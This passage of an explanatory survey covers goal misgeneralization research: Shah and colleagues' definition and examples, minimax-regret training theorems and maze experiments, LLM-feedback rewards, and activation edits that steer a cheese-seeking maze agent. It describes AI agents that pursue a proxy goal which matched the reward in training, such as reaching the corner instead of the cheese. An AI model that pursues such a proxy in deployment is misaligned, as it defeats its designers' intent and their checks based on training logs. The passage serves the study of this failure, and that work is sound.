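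Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined the problem in a way that applies outside games too. On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a network receives correct feedback in training and, in the test setting,

- it is capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it perform the task well;
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal;
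- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The first condition excludes networks that stop working. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot and kept losing points.

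One of their tests used a language model instead of a game. They gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so none of them distinguished "ask for whatever is unknown" from "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", even though the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

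Another example shows that a few training cases that separate two goals may not be enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that gained points for eating apples, lost points when monsters touched it, and could pick up shields for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The short episodes did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which regularly included a period without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

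### Distinguishing levels and minimax regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the share of separating levels in theorems and experiments. It defines these levels using a policy's return. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than C.

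A level with the coin on a high ledge distinguishes agents that seek the coin from agents that seek the wall, because the fastest run to the wall misses the coin. If the coin instead fills a narrow corridor halfway along the level, every agent that reaches the wall has to touch it, so training on that level would not discourage an agent that seeks only the wall.

Their first theorem concerns the usual aim of training, which is to maximize average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in use, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard is optimal for the proxy goal in use, where its return on the true goal is more than βC below the best.

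The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.005, for example, it meets a training threshold of ε = 0.01. If every level in deployment is C-distinguishing with C = 0.8, it loses more than 0.8 per level.

If α is 0, training contains no levels that separate the two goals. The theorem then holds even for ε = 0, so a policy that is exactly optimal in training may still pursue the proxy. The coin-only and wall-only agents produced identical logs for the same reason. If α is above 0, an exactly optimal policy would have to get the separating levels right. A trained policy may still get them wrong, because mistakes on rare levels barely lower its average performance. The theorem proves only that a policy can pursue the proxy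 while staying within ε of optimal in training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which policy training would find.

The second theorem replaces the average with regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to reduce that regret. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels the adversary could choose, including the mixture in use.

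The guarantee depends on the adversary being able to choose levels that separate the two goals. If the set of possible levels contained none, the theorem would still hold for that set but would not cover levels where the coin is away from the wall.

Their experiments used three maze games. In one, the mouse's cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as comparisons, and tested each agent on 256 levels, nearly all of which separated the goals. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels at random from the fixed mixture.

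| Game | Share of separating levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

Two games that both rewarded reaching the cheese needed shares that differed tenfold, so the 2% that largely corrected the CoinRun agent is not a general threshold.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer separating levels, because their adversaries replayed the ones they found. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were separating, and some worked below that. The strongest method used an adversary that also edits levels and an exact calculation of the best possible return. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When the exact calculation was replaced with an estimate from the agent's own best attempts, the method did worse than standard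 training in keys and chests. An agent that rarely opens many chests by chance produces too low an estimate on hard levels.

When the training mixture contains no levels that separate the two goals, an adversary that only replays levels has no such levels to amplify. An adversary that edits levels could still prevent the failure, but only when its edits could create them. These levels therefore had to come from either the mixture or the editing rules.

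Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this requirement among their assumptions. They assume that the agent can train on levels that separate the proxy from the true goal once the method finds them, though they do not need to know the proxy or those levels in advance. If no such level is accessible before the agent is used, they write, other assumptions may be necessary, and they refer to work on agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. They also assume that the reward is right on the separating levels. This second assumption would also fail for the network that learned from human ratings, because even if the adversary found a convincing wrong answer, the rater would reward it.

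In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) found that better feedback could not make up for levels missing from training in the cheese maze. They gave an agent the ordinary reward for the first two thirds of training, then let it play mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 compared pairs of these runs, and a reward model learned from its preferences. The agent finished training on the original mazes, using the reward model's output as its reward.

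This improved the agent's test scores for seven sizes of the cheese region, most of all for a region of 4 × 4 squares. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then produce the same run in every training maze, so no reward model can score them differently. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner had influenced the reward model, but the agent never received the model's reward in any of them.

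### Editing the activations of a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese agents. In the agent's 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was always on a random free square of the top right-hand 5 × 5 region, so it was often a few steps from the corner square itself.

Before making any edits, the team ran the agent on mazes with the cheese anywhere and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 region and the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the fork or to the top right. A regression on three such distances predicted its choice correctly 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The agent therefore pursued both goals, depending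 on the maze, and no experiment on the training mazes could have shown this.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, whose activation consists of 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the positive numbers in 11 channels moved with it.

| Edit | Change in behaviour | Comparison |
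|---|---|---|
| Replace the 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere | The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes | 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes |
| Set one number in channel 55 to 5.5 | The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze | It worked less well far from the route to the top right |
| Subtract the "cheese vector", the activation with cheese minus the activation without it | The mouse was much less likely to go for the cheese | Adding the vector had no effect |
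| Add a "top-right vector" | The mouse was more likely to go to the corner | Subtracting the vector had no effect |

The labels "cheese" and "top-right" come from the mazes that Mini and colleagues used to find the channels and vectors. They could move or remove the cheese without changing the walls, so they had pairs of inputs that differed only in the cheese.

If the cheese had always been in the corner and nobody could edit a maze, the team would have faced the problem of the three encoders, because a channel that is positive at the top right might register the cheese or the corner. Running the encoder on one maze with the cheese moved to the left would show whether the positive values follow the cheese. The patch also shows that the later layers use these channels to choose a move, which moving the cheese alone cannot show.

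Replacing the channels' activations changed the agent's move in 11% of mazes even when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry information besides the cheese's location. That location also affects the agent's moves through other parts of the network. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, Mini and colleagues scored how likely the mouse was to walk straight to a chosen square, averaging the probabilities of the moves along the way. Editing channel 55 gave a score of 0.647 and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695, but moving the real cheese scored higher than either.

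The team's own account of the work, a blog post also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, explains how they checked the cheese vector. They calculated it with the mouse on its starting square. Writing c for the activation there with cheese and n for the activation without it, the edit gives

c − (c − n) = n,

so on that square it exactly reproduces what the network computes for a maze without cheese. As the mouse moves away, the equation no longer holds and the edit becomes an extrapolation. They could check the extrapolation by taking the cheese out of the maze. The edited agent sometimes behaved just as it did without cheese and sometimes differently.

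They also tried each vector in other mazes. A vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was in the same place, and often if it was nearby, but usually did nothing when the cheese was elsewhere. "Cheese at this spot" therefore describes the vector more accurately than "desire for cheese", which they learned by moving the cheese. Random vectors of similar size made the agent incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network.

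The label on the top-right vector rests on weaker evidence. Mini and colleagues meant to compare a maze with a copy whose open area reaches further up, but the formula in their paper includes the cheese in the original maze and not in the copy. If they calculated the vector that way, it mixes the corner with the cheese, just as the joint direction in the coin game mixes the coin with the wall.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of test to define intention formally. It asks whether an agent would change its behaviour if it were certain to get the coin anyway, so applying the definition requires moving the coin. An agent that would still run to the end of the level did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when the coin is right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

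### Edits to other agents

Researchers have since edited agents for which it is harder to find inputs that separate the two goals. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) steers robots whose control networks began as models of images and text. The researchers group a network's internal directions by associated words, then strengthen a group such as "slow" to change how the robot moves, without retraining the network. The labels come from language, not from the robot's behaviour. The paper lists as limitations that one group can contain both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", with inconsistent effects, and that training on robot tasks may change what the directions do.

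As with measuring the coin's direction in a second game, the label holds only if the direction means the same thing in both settings. The paper's design supports the claim that strengthening the group changes the robot's movement. Showing that the group makes the robot careful would require tasks in which careful robots and stuck robots behave differently.

*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to a game in which the mouse collects up to three keys before it can reach a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. If a channel responds to the blue key, a researcher can't tell from ordinary levels whether it responds to the color blue or to the key that must be fetched first. Shuffling the order would create levels that separate the two, just as moving the cheese did.

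Two other studies are more about planning than about which of two goals an agent has. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) intervenes on the internal plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and tracks how the agent's representations of planning concepts emerge during training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a language model in a grid world and changes the grid in controlled ways, which can separate goals that coincide in ordinary grids. It also trains simple classifiers called probes to read the model's beliefs about the grid and its planned moves from its activations. A probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but a researcher would need to edit the activations to show that the model acts on it.

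### Does the learning bias settle the matter?

A critic might object that the agent's response to a lone coin is not undetermined. The training method, the network's architecture and the starting weights make some solutions easier to reach than others, and this inductive bias determines what the agent does on combinations it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random starting points, so the bias may be predictable.

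The critic is right that the learning bias helps determine the agent's response, but the researcher can't infer that bias from the training levels, because agents with different biases can produce the same training log. Shah and colleagues similarly describe two parameter settings for a network that both do well in training but behave differently at test. Which one training finds depends on the learning bias and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

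One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows two biases in a single agent. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, and both were trained on the same levels. The critic gave its highest values to frames in which the agent was touching the end wall, and in a test with 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those values. The actor ran through the permeable wall and kept going. Because the actor and critic had different jobs, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning biases, but it does show that the two generalised differently.

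Knowledge of the bias can still help if it comes from outside the log. If designers trained ten similar agents, tested them with the coin moved, and saw nine run past it, they could reasonably bet 9 to 1 that the next agent would too. The new agent's log would not change those odds, which would rest entirely on the tests of the other ten agents and the assumption that the new one resembles them.

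Researchers don't yet have a general rule for making such predictions. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler to detect, or that the agent encounters more often than the reward, but they leave open which proxies are most likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this question in a small, controlled setting, with some agents trained to seek one object and others trained to seek two different objects in successive stages. It tests how well the agents' training history, or the behaviour of similar agents, predicts what they do in new situations.

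Knowing this bias would be most useful for a network like the one trained on human ratings, whose designers can't easily build cases that separate the two goals. They would have to learn the bias on tasks where they can check the answers, then assume that the network has the same bias on tasks where they can't.
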